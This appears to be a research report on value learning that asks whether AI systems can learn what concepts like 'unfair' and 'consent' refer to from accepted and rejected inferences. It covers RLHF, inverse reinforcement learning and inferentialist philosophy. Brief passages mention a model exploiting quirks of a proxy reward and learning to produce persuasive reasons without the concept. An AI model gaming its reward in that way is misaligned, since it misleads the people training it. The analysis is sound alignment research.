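# Learning what value concepts refer to from the inferences people accept and reject

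## The question: verdicts, inferences and what a concept stands for

Value learning is the branch of AI research that aims to have machines learn what people value and act on it. People express much of what they value through concepts like "unfair", "wrong" and "consent". Developers mostly teach these concepts by having people label cases or choose between two answers, then training a model to predict the labels and choices. A less explored idea is to have the model learn which arguments involving a concept people accept and reject, and infer from that what the concept refers to.

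Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of workplace stories that people have labelled fair or unfair, then uses it to sort staff complaints. One complaint is about shifts, which staff claim online, first come, first served. One employee gets every good shift because her AI agent puts in her claim milliseconds after the list opens. None of the labelled stories covers this, but they do include a man who gets up at five to be first in line (fair) and a manager's nephew who sneaks a forbidden look at the list the night before (unfair). Both labels are consistent with unfairness meaning breaking the rules, in which case the employee did nothing unfair. They are also consistent with it meaning having an advantage that the others could not have had, in which case she probably was unfair. The model will classify the complaint even though these labels don't settle which meaning is right.

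In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this sort of gap the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it, so his past behaviour doesn't reveal it. The gap widens as systems become more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes has to be right about more of them. Extrapolating from past cases works worst for outcomes that are unprecedented.

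### Concepts, extension and reference

A concept is what a person uses to think of something as unfair, or as gold. It is distinct from the word, so a Portuguese speaker who has never met the English word "unfair" can have the concept. The *extension* of a concept is the set of actual and possible cases to which it applies. The extension of "gold" includes every lump of the metal, even those nobody has dug up, and excludes pyrite, no matter how many prospectors mistake it for gold.

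A concept's *reference* is the thing or property in the world that it stands for, here a certain metal. (Philosophers often use "reference" for the relation between the concept and the thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reference* (2003) does, but the difference matters little here.) Reference is distinct from extension, because the property that a set of cases shares is not the set itself. The two are easy to confuse, since what a concept stands for determines which cases it covers. In ordinary geometry, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" cover exactly the same figures, but one is about sides and the other about angles.

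A learner with the complete extension of "unfair" would hardly need anything else in order to classify cases. What it gets is a small sample of people's opinions about the extension, with mistakes in it. For a long time most people saw nothing unfair in barring women from the professions. Most people now think that their predecessors were wrong, and wrong *about fairness*, as opposed to being right about some other thing that went by the same name. For that to make sense, "unfair" has to stand for something other than the collection of cases its users would put under it. (Whether there is any such property for moral concepts to stand for is a contested matter in metaethics.)

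People can also refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Saul Kripke's example of someone who has only overheard the name of the physicist Feynman. That person can ask who Feynman is, and the question is about Feynman. On the theory Kripke helped develop, the name refers to him because a chain of speakers links it back to whoever first gave it to him. Perhaps a language model that picks up the word "unfair" from human text can refer to unfairness in the same way, with as little knowledge. That wouldn't help with the shifts, though. The person asking about Feynman couldn't pick him out of a room of physicists, and a system that has to act on "unfair" needs to be able to identify what is unfair.

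A *verdict* is a final judgment on a case, given as a label, a rating, or a choice between two options. An *inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion, which a person may accept or reject. In "She only had soup and they split the bill evenly, so that was unfair," the judgment of unfairness is the conclusion. In "That was unfair, so I'll pay her back," it is the premise, and the conclusion is an intention. The conclusion could also be a belief or a feeling.

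### How models learn from verdicts

Today's chatbots learned much of their manner from people's verdicts on their answers. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it in three stages. In the first, developers take a language model that can only continue text, collect demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers), and train the model to produce similar answers.

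Then come comparisons. The model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person picks the better. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old: one answer has the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, the other has people building a special rocket. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. They assume that the probability of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

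$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would change nothing. (Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model.)

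In the last stage, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that scored well. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model from the first stage. The penalty makes it harder for the language model to exploit quirks of the scoring, which is a real danger because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective".

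Training recipes have since grown more complicated. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI systems, and in mathematics and programming developers can skip the reward model and reward answers that a program has checked. No program checks whether a shift rota is unfair, so training on questions like that still depends on somebody's judgment. The reward model learns only which answer won the moon-landing comparison. The annotator presumably had a reason, such as that six-year-olds don't know the word "culminated", but the data doesn't include it. Some newer methods, known as process supervision, do reward the steps that lead to an answer. The research literature mostly shares this focus on choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them leave "values" undefined and use preferences instead.

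Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learned moral verdicts more directly. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model. That is a good score, but it covers only the kinds of cases annotators had judged, and visitors to the public demo soon tried others. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi is very old by the standards of the field, and these errors are no guide to current models. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more lasting criticism, which is that Delphi can only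 approximate the moral judgments of the population it learned from, so a perfect score would include copying that population's mistakes.

### The proposal

The alternative is to treat the inferences people accept and reject as the data, and to look for the concept that makes sense of the pattern. In the case of the shifts, researchers would ask people whether they accept two arguments: "She broke no rule, so it was fair" and "The others had no way of getting an agent like hers, so it was unfair." They would then add premises, such as that the company had offered the agent to everyone and only she took it up. (Philosophers call an added premise that spoils a good inference a *defeater*.) Suppose people reject the first argument, accept the second, and take the second back once they hear about the offer. Their responses count against the idea that unfairness is just rule-breaking, although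 that idea fitted every label. They support the idea that unfairness has to do with advantages closed to others, which can be used to judge the case of the woman with the agent and gives a reason to suspect any old label that conflicts with it.

One can write this as Bayesian inference. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about what the concept stands for, $s_i$ a step put to people, and $a_i$ their response to it. Then

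$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, h).$$

The procedure is less tidy than the formula suggests. All the difficulty is in the last factor, the probability that people accept a step *given* that the concept stands for a particular thing. To estimate that probability, the learner needs an account of how often, and in what ways, people reason badly about that thing.

Data of roughly this kind already exists. For the ETHICS dataset, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers described how a character usually treats someone, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. Another task uses claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". Together the two tasks have about 27,000 examples, and *JETHICS* (2025) repeats the exercise in Japanese. Accepting an inference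 has the same format as a verdict, but it judges an argument instead of a case. However, the ETHICS models only learn to predict "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and they aren't trained to find an idea of justice that would explain the answers. The labels are also weaker than acceptance, because a justification counted as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person offering it.

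Two pieces of modelling work are also related. De Font-Reaulx wants machines to infer values from other values. For example, someone who believes that vaccines help and learns that Miriam wants to avoid the flu can conclude that she will want the vaccine. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that watches simulated people walk through a maze and infers which goal they prefer. Some walkers don't realise that certain blocks have passages through them. A learner that considers only preferences concludes, confidently and wrongly, that these walkers prefer the goal they know how to reach. A learner that also models how the walkers understand the maze infers their preferences correctly. Neither work uses accepted and rejected arguments as evidence, but both gain from modelling the reasons behind a choice.

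Research on consent may be the closest thing to a trial of the proposal, with researchers doing by hand what the machine is supposed to do. Courts and philosophers mostly accept the inference "she was tricked, so her consent does not count". In surveys of American adults, Sommers found in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that most laypeople do not. In one study, 111 people read about a woman who sleeps with a man either because he lied about being married or because he threatened to spread her secret. They then rated how far she had consented on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 75.7 among those who read about the lie and 31.4 among those who read about the threat, although people in a pilot study had rated the two about equally wrong.

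Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, suggest that this pattern comes from a concept on which consent depends on having the capacity to decide autonomously, whether or not one uses it on the occasion. Lay people do think that some lies invalidate consent, however, and Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, examines the idea that these are lies about the essence of the act. She notes that this idea is circular unless "essence" can be measured without asking about consent. She tries two linguistic tests, and only one predicts people's judgments about consent.

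### Three questions

Whether any of this is better than collecting more labels depends partly on whether inferences carry information that verdicts lack. In another of Sommers's studies, a surgeon performs a minor operation that the patient either refused outright or agreed to because he lied about her insurance. Respondents saw more consent when he had lied, and they also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes (5.0, against 6.2 when she had refused, on a seven-point scale). So they drew moral consequences from the consent they saw. A sceptic will say that the punishment rating is just a second verdict, and that enough well-chosen verdicts would provide all the information needed. De Font-Reaulx partly answers this objection by arguing that a ranking of outcomes can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and being free of flu, but not that she values one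 *because of* the other.

Inferences may be informative without being enough to fix reference. Judges and laypeople differ on whether to infer from trickery that consent is invalid. If the inferences people accept determine what their concept stands for, the two groups may be talking about different things and not disagreeing. If they are talking about the same thing, one side is wrong about it, and something besides each group's own inferences has to determine what that thing is. Philosophers who explain meaning by a concept's role in reasoning, its inferential role, have to address this problem, and they disagree about what that role includes for moral concepts. Sinclair, in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, argues for including connections to motivation.

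A learner may also get a distorted view of people's inferences. Respondents who called the deceived woman's agreement consensual might only have meant that she said yes. Sommers tested this by running the comparison with threats, since a threatened woman also says yes, and the low scores for threats largely ruled it out. That study addressed one misreading of one word, and other distortions are harder to test for. The reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. Dataset builders may discard the most informative disagreements, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they removed examples from ETHICS on which workers disagreed. A model rewarded for giving reasons people accept may simply get good at writing them without learning the concept.

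## What verdicts leave open and what inferences add

We can test whether inferences carry information that verdicts lack by counting possibilities in a small example. Suppose people are dividing the payment for a job, and only three facts about a division could matter: whether the shares were equal, whether everyone did equal work, and whether everyone agreed. Suppose also that when the work was unequal, unequal shares always favour whoever did more. These three facts give eight types of case. "Unfair" could apply to any subset of the eight, so it has $2^8 = 256$ possible extensions.

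People now label the four types with equal work, and they call a type unfair only when the shares are unequal and not everyone agreed to them. Nobody has labelled the other four types, so $2^4 = 16$ extensions still fit the labels. One is the rule that unequal shares are unfair unless everyone agreed to them. Another is that pay has to match work unless everyone agreed to something else. The two rules conflict when one of two painters does three quarters of a job and, without discussing it, takes three quarters of the money. More labels from teams that share the work equally would not decide between the rules, however many were collected.

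Suppose we then ask people about three arguments. They accept "Everyone agreed, so it is not unfair", which settles two of the open types and leaves 4 extensions. They also accept "Equal shares for unequal work without agreement, so unfair", which leaves 2. They reject "Unequal shares without agreement, so unfair", which means they think it has at least one exception. This argument covers only two types of case, and people have already called the one with equal work unfair, so the exception must be the painters' case, which leaves one extension.

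| Shares | Work | Everyone agreed | Unfair | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | yes | no | label |
| equal | equal | no | no | label |
| unequal | equal | yes | no | label |
| unequal | equal | no | yes | label |
| equal | unequal | yes | no | first argument |
| unequal | unequal | yes | no | first argument |
| equal | unequal | no | yes | second argument |
| unequal | unequal | no | no | third argument, rejected |

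On this concept, a division is unfair when pay doesn't match work and not everyone agreed to it.

The count depends on "accept" meaning "accept without exceptions". If people accept the first argument but would make an exception for someone who agreed under threat, the argument no longer settles both types. The example also treats the meanings of its three features as already known. Equal work could mean equal hours, equal effort or equal results, and it isn't obvious that a trainee who nodded because the boss was watching has agreed. A real learner would have to work out what "agreed" means from the same sort of evidence as "unfair", and in the extreme case it could reinterpret the whole vocabulary at once while keeping every accepted argument.

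### Is an inference just a bundle of verdicts?

Four more labels would have done the same job as the three arguments, so a sceptic can fairly say that the arguments saved only one question. In a world with eight fixed types, accepting an argument amounts to labelling every type it covers. The second argument covers only one type, so accepting it is equivalent to giving one label.

An inference replaces more verdicts as the number of features grows, though. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 types of case, and "Everyone agreed, so it is not unfair" settles half of them. One could still call the inference a set of 524,288 verdicts, but nobody could collect that many one at a time.

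Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) formalise this dispute in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. Their learner classifies each new example by pointing to an old one with the same label. When the learner gets one wrong, the teacher supplies the right label and a feature that separates the two examples. If the learner takes a horse for a zebra, for instance, the teacher points out that the horse has no stripes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that if the teacher's feature always applies only to the example at hand (in effect, "because it's this one"), the best possible learner makes exactly as many mistakes in the worst case as it would with labels alone, so the sceptic is right about reasons of that kind.

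General reasons, by contrast, can greatly reduce a learner's mistakes. In one construction, the examples are infinite strings of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at one secret position. An adversary who chooses the examples can make a learner that gets only labels go wrong on every round, but a learner that also gets reasons goes wrong only once, because the first reason reveals the position.

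But relying on people's reasons also makes a learner more sensitive to bad teaching. Suppose the learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the teacher gives up to $k$ faulty answers. With labels alone, the worst-case total is $k$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{kd} + d$. With reasons, it can be about $k$ times $d$. For $d = 10$ and $k = 10$, the learner makes somewhere between 98 and 120 mistakes on the hardest problems. In these problems, the learner keeps comparing new examples with one that the teacher mislabelled. It gets useless reasons back and can't detect this until it has made $d$ mistakes. Faulty answers do less damage in other problems.

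*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of feedback for a learner that is looking for a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps, with $S$ options for each step. If the feedback only indicates whether the whole chain is right, the difficulty grows as $S^L$. If it identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty grows as $S \times L$, and if it also gives the correction, as $L$. With ten options and five steps, those figures are 100,000, 50 and 5. The result assumes that the learner can already tell which hypotheses a piece of feedback rules out. This is reasonable for "step three is wrong", but a learner that could already do this for "he took advantage of her" would know a good part of what a value learner is supposed to find out.

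The sceptic's picture also has trouble with defeaters. People accept "He took twice as much as she did, so that was unfair" and take it back on learning that he did twice the work. Neither answer corresponds to a row of the table, since each row fixes all three features and the first argument mentions only one. Together the answers show what people assume by default and which fact overrides that assumption. The sceptic can correctly redescribe the answers as two labels, one on a sparse story and one on a fuller story. But the information comes from the two stories differing in a single premise, and ordinary collections of labels seldom contain such pairs.

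Some inferences have conclusions that don't classify anything. Suppose the painters' firm has a rulebook that forbids exactly the divisions the table marks as unfair. No label on these eight types can separate "unfair" from "against the rulebook". The inference "so I owe her an apology" can, if people draw it from the first and not from the second. A defender of verdicts could reply that labels on cases from a possible firm with a different rulebook would also separate the two concepts. But somebody has to think of asking about that firm, and the apology inference gives the learner a reason to ask.

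### Values that follow from other values

The unlabelled rows are a small example of the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx concedes that statistics can sometimes fill such gaps. Spotify, for example, uses other listeners' tastes to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. There is no such data for an unprecedented outcome, but people can still predict what others would want. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he assumes that the cousin values health and bodily integrity.

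He proposes to have machines do the same with a simple sum. The value of an outcome $o$ is whatever it is worth in itself, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

In his example, Miriam wants to avoid the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, then her expected loss falls from 20 to 5. Being vaccinated is therefore worth 15 to her, even if she gets nothing out of the jab itself. If she found out she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner that only saw her get vaccinated might conclude that she likes being vaccinated, and keep booking jabs for her after she became immune.

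This works well for means and ends, but less clearly for fairness. Paying the painters equally for unequal work is what the unfairness consists in, not a cause of it, so the formula has no probability to work with. A learner would need another kind of link, from the features of a case to the concept. The three arguments about payment supplied links of this kind. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because they think it is harmless.

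### How much behaviour reveals

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has studied a similar gap for preferences. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches what someone does and looks for a reward function (a score for each situation or action) that would make this behaviour sensible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, even when the behaviour is optimal and the learner knows all of it. A function that scores everything zero always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell had the learner choose among the candidates by rules of thumb, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

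How much ambiguity remains depends on the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could infer about the reward from unlimited data of various kinds. Optimal behaviour reveals little beyond which actions are best. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour reveal more, and noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the options, but when people err more often on close options, their errors also reveal how close the options are, provided the learner knows the exact form of the noise. Under that condition, noisy comparisons of every possible stretch determine the reward for everything that can happen.

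Some of the ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a courier takes a short cut that is flooded half the time, and he can't tell whether it is until he gets there. The short cut is worth 1 to him, wet or dry, but a learner might conclude that it is worth 10 when dry and −8 when wet. Those values also average 1, so both accounts predict the same choices of route, however long the learner watches. If the short cut starts flooding nine days in ten, it is still worth 1 to the courier, but the learner now values it at −6.2 and would choose the long way round for him. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner can identify only such averages of the rewards, a change in what actions lead to can leave its estimates essentially unconstrained wherever the change applies.

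Asking the courier about an argument would have exposed the error, because he would have rejected "It's flooded today, so take the main road". The question works because it concerns a situation he never faces, in which he knows about the flood in advance. Comparisons of finished trips would have worked too, since they separate wet trips from dry ones, so arguments have an advantage here over watching behaviour but not over every kind of verdict. Skalse and colleagues also show that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone when each settles something that the other leaves open. They add that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the reward learned from the comparisons used to train chatbots is only partially identified and depends on which comparisons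 developers happened to collect.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the person acts sensibly, apart from some noise. But someone who loses at chess every week may want to win and play badly, or may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

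Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out such silly planners, if it means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the silly pairs contain hardly anything else. For example, one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else, and call the person perfectly rational. A realistic pair has to contain much more, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They admit that this half of the argument is informal. Worse, if a realistic pair fits, so does its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and plans to get as little of it as possible. Describing the mirror image takes only two extra minus signs. Watching the person in more situations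 won't necessarily rule it out, because it can fit there too.

The same trick undermines the payment example. Counting left only one extension because we assumed that people's answers were correct. If the learner may suppose that people err in any pattern, all 256 extensions fit every label and every response to an argument. The theorem applies to inferences too, because accepting an argument is also behaviour.

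In practice, researchers assume a particular planner, usually one that chooses better options more often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every such assumption will be wrong somewhere, since a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong planner leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a very wrong one.

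### Learning how people read each other

Rane and colleagues study one way for the assumed planner to be wrong, which is that the person sees the situation differently from the observer. Someone standing in a bike lane probably doesn't want to be hit by a bicycle; they may not have noticed that it is a bike lane. The learner in their model therefore infers two things from a path $\zeta$ at once, the reward function $R$ and the person's own picture $\tilde T$ of what actions lead to:

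$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

An ordinary learner puts the true picture $T$ in place of $\tilde T$. The loss in performance from doing so can be as large as

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, the last factor measures how far the two pictures differ, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the future. The fraction in front multiplies the largest reward by 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and by 9,900 when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can be expensive over a long horizon.

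In the hardest of the maze simulations, a walker prefers a pink goal but doesn't know about the passages through the blocks, so the walker can reach it in only one of three mazes and settles for a yellow goal in the other two. Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people the walkers' paths and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the three easier scenarios, 98 or 99% answered correctly, compared with 70% in the hardest. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint learner and at 0.76 with those of the ordinary one, although a correlation based on four points is weak evidence. The researchers had also told the joint learner that the only possible misunderstanding concerned the passages, and nobody could list the possible misunderstandings for a concept like "unfair".

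People can often distinguish what someone wants from what they have misunderstood. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from everyday agreement on such judgments that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which they can't have learned from observation alone. One seemingly attractive approach is to have a machine learn these assumptions from how people interpret each other, then apply them to everyone.

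The objection is that the procedures people use to infer preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. The machine would have to learn these procedures from what people say about one another, which requires a model of how people err when they say such things, so the theorem applies again.

The maze experiment supports the objection more than it first seems to. The researchers gave participants a planner by telling them that each walker always picks the preferred colour if it seems accessible, so participants didn't have to bring all their own assumptions. Without that planner, a participant could have assumed that the walkers avoid what they like.

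Still, the theorem is about learners that see only behaviour. Two programs can give identical answers and work differently inside, so evidence about how people arrive at their judgments could separate candidates that behaviour can't. This would require an assumption about which part of the workings counts as a preference, but a much narrower one than a complete theory of human error. Learning the procedure once and using it on everybody would also save a lot of work, though it wouldn't remove any ambiguity.

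Inferences help here by showing which judgments people withdraw after learning more. When people withdraw "that was unfair" after hearing that everyone had agreed, it is natural to assume that they are correcting a mistake rather than making one. The data don't prove this assumption, and it is false under the mirror-image theory. But anyone who accepts it can use withdrawals to learn where people's first judgments go wrong, which isn't possible with a set of labels that includes no withdrawals.

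### Finite use and unlimited rules

There is an older puzzle that doesn't depend on people making mistakes. Kripke presented it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where

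$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so that to be faithful to her past meaning she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. It doesn't help to appeal to what she *would* answer, because she would answer only finitely many questions in her life, and she would get some of those wrong. To set the wrong answers aside, one already has to know which function she means.

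The same objection applies to arguments. People may have accepted "Everyone agreed, so it is not unfair" every time they heard it, but they have heard it only finitely many times, and perhaps never about a sum above a million dollars. Their answers would then also fit a rule on which agreement stops mattering above a million. One can ask people to accept the argument "whatever the sum", but they have used the word "whatever" only finitely many times too, so the same doubt applies to what they mean by it. The main advantage of arguments over labels was their generality, which the learner must partly assume.

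A machine that gives bent rules like quus a low prior probability, as any sensible learner does, will rarely go wrong about addition. But Kripke's sceptic asks what *makes it the case* that someone means plus, and a prior can't settle that, because it only ranks the candidate rules. In the solution Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf, we say that someone means green by "green" when her use agrees with ours (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). Agreement with the community is a workable test for "green" and "plus". A learner that used it as the test for "unfair" could catch individuals misapplying the word, but it could never find that a whole community had been wrong to think it fair to bar women from the professions.

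## Inferential role: meaning as a pattern of reasoning

So far, this report has treated inferences as evidence of what a concept refers to. Many philosophers go further and hold that having the concept "unfair" just is being able to reason with it in the right way. On this view, a learner that recovered the pattern of reasoning would have the concept's meaning, but it might still not have its reference.

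The *inferential role* of a concept is the pattern of inferences into and out of judgments that use it. When people hear that someone tormented an animal for fun, they infer that it was cruel, and from that they infer that it ought to stop. The role also includes inferences people would make if the occasion arose. *Inferentialism* is the family of views on which this role makes up, or determines, what the concept means. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, contrast it with views that start from reference, on which people use the word "Vienna" as they do because it stands for Vienna. Inferentialists instead explain what the word stands for by how people use it. They also start from whole sentences, because a single word can't be a premise. The role of "cruel" is what it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

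### From Sellars to Brandom

In 1953 Wilfrid Sellars defended *material inference*, inference that is good because of its content and not its logical form. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, gives the example that "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is good and "It is raining, so the streets will be dry" is bad, although both have the same logical form, with one simple sentence inferred from another.

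Adding the premise "Whenever it rains, the streets get wet" would make the good inference formally valid, but that premise is false of covered streets, so it needs an exception, and probably more after that. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) uses the step from "I have twenty dollars" to "I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback". A valid version would need a premise about a shop that sells paperbacks, another about getting there, and so on. People accept the short version without going through these premises. They also accept "She broke her promise, so she owes him an apology", though nobody could list everything that excuses a broken promise.

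Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, both of whom Sinclair quotes, located the role in an individual's mind. Harman wrote in 1982 that the content of a concept depends on its functional role in a person's psychology. Block described that role as the concept's part in thinking and deliberation and, more generally, in "mediating between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs". On this view, Ana's thought is about cruelty because of what typically leads her to it and what she goes on to think, want and do. Murzi and Steinberger call this broader notion *conceptual role* and use "inferential role" only for the part that consists of inferences, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

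In Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and a sentence means what it does because of how asserting it changes the score. Someone who asserts a sentence takes on a *commitment* to it and to what follows from it. She has an *entitlement* to the claim if she has the right to make it, for instance because she can give a good reason. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Simonelli's *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023) gives the example "The ball is red". Someone who claims this is committed to "The ball is colored" and can't be entitled to "The ball is green". If she also claims that a cube is pink, she is committed to the ball being darker than the cube.

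*Cathoristic logic* (2014) recounts that Brandom defined entailment in terms of incompatibility. A claim $p$ entails a claim $q$ when everything incompatible with $q$ is also incompatible with $p$. "The ball is scarlet" entails "The ball is red" because anything that rules out the ball being red also rules out it being scarlet. People could make incompatible claims before their language had a word for "not".

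Theories of inferential role also differ over whether the role consists of the inferences people are disposed to make or the ones they ought to make. If it consists of the inferences they are disposed to make, then a fallacy that everyone commits is part of the meaning, a problem close to the one Kripke's sceptic raised about addition. If it consists of the inferences they ought to make, then a community that found it fair to bar women from the professions may have been misapplying its own concept of fairness. But a learner can observe only what people do infer, which on this second view is just evidence about the role, so the learner again needs a theory of how people go wrong.

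### Letting in perception and action

Brandom distinguishes three grades of inferentialism:

- *Weak inferentialism* holds that a concept must have inferential connections to have any content, but may need other things as well. Brandom thinks nearly everyone accepts this.
- *Strong inferentialism* holds that inferential connections are all there is to content, in a broad sense of "inferential".
- *Hyper-inferentialism* holds that inferences from claims to other claims are enough.

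On the usual reading, strong inferentialism counts perception and action as part of the inferential role. Seeing a red traffic light entitles a driver to claim that it is red, although what she sees is not itself a claim. She can then move from the claim "The light is red" to pressing the brake. Following Sellars, philosophers call the first step a *language entry* and the second a *language exit*. Hyper-inferentialism counts only steps from one claim to another, such as the step from "The light is red" to "Drivers must stop". Weak inferentialism allows perception and action to matter to content without counting them as part of the role.

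The difference between the strong and hyper versions matters for value concepts because much of their use lies in their *practical role*, which is to lead people to choose, intend, blame or feel guilt. On the strong version, the meaning of "unfair" can include the step from "That was unfair" to paying someone back, whereas the hyper version allows only the step to the claim "I ought to pay her back."

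Simonelli argues that most commentators misread Brandom, who is a hyper-inferentialist, and that strong inferentialism is circular. Strong inferentialism explains the meaning of "red" partly by the rule that someone who sees a red thing may call it red, and this rule already uses the concept of red. Simonelli proposes bringing in perception through claims about perceivers instead. For example, from "The ball is in front of Nora", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", one may infer "Nora sees that the ball is red".

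The circularity is a problem for a philosopher trying to explain what it is for something to be red. It is less of a problem for an engineer, who can connect a camera and supply labelled pictures without any theory of red. "Cruel" is harder for both, because labelling the pictures would already require deciding what is cruel.

### Role and reference

Arguments that meaning is inferential role don't establish that inferential role determines reference, though people often conflate the two claims. Sinclair gives the example of "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" and "most evil individual of the 20th century", which refer to the same man. Somebody can believe that the Chancellor liked dogs without believing it of the century's most evil individual, so there must be more to these concepts than what they refer to. The different inferences people draw with them are a natural candidate for the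 rest. This suggests that inferential role is at least part of meaning, but it leaves open what makes either phrase refer to that man.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is the standard reason for doubting that a word's inferential role is enough to determine what it refers to. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", for instance that it quenches thirst and puts out fires. Yet the word presumably stood for H₂O on Earth and XYZ on the other planet. One possible response is to include the causal link between the liquid and the word in the role, which philosophers then call a *wide* role. But Block observed that wide roles "look like a traditional theory of reference", so this response gives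 up the idea that inferences determine reference.

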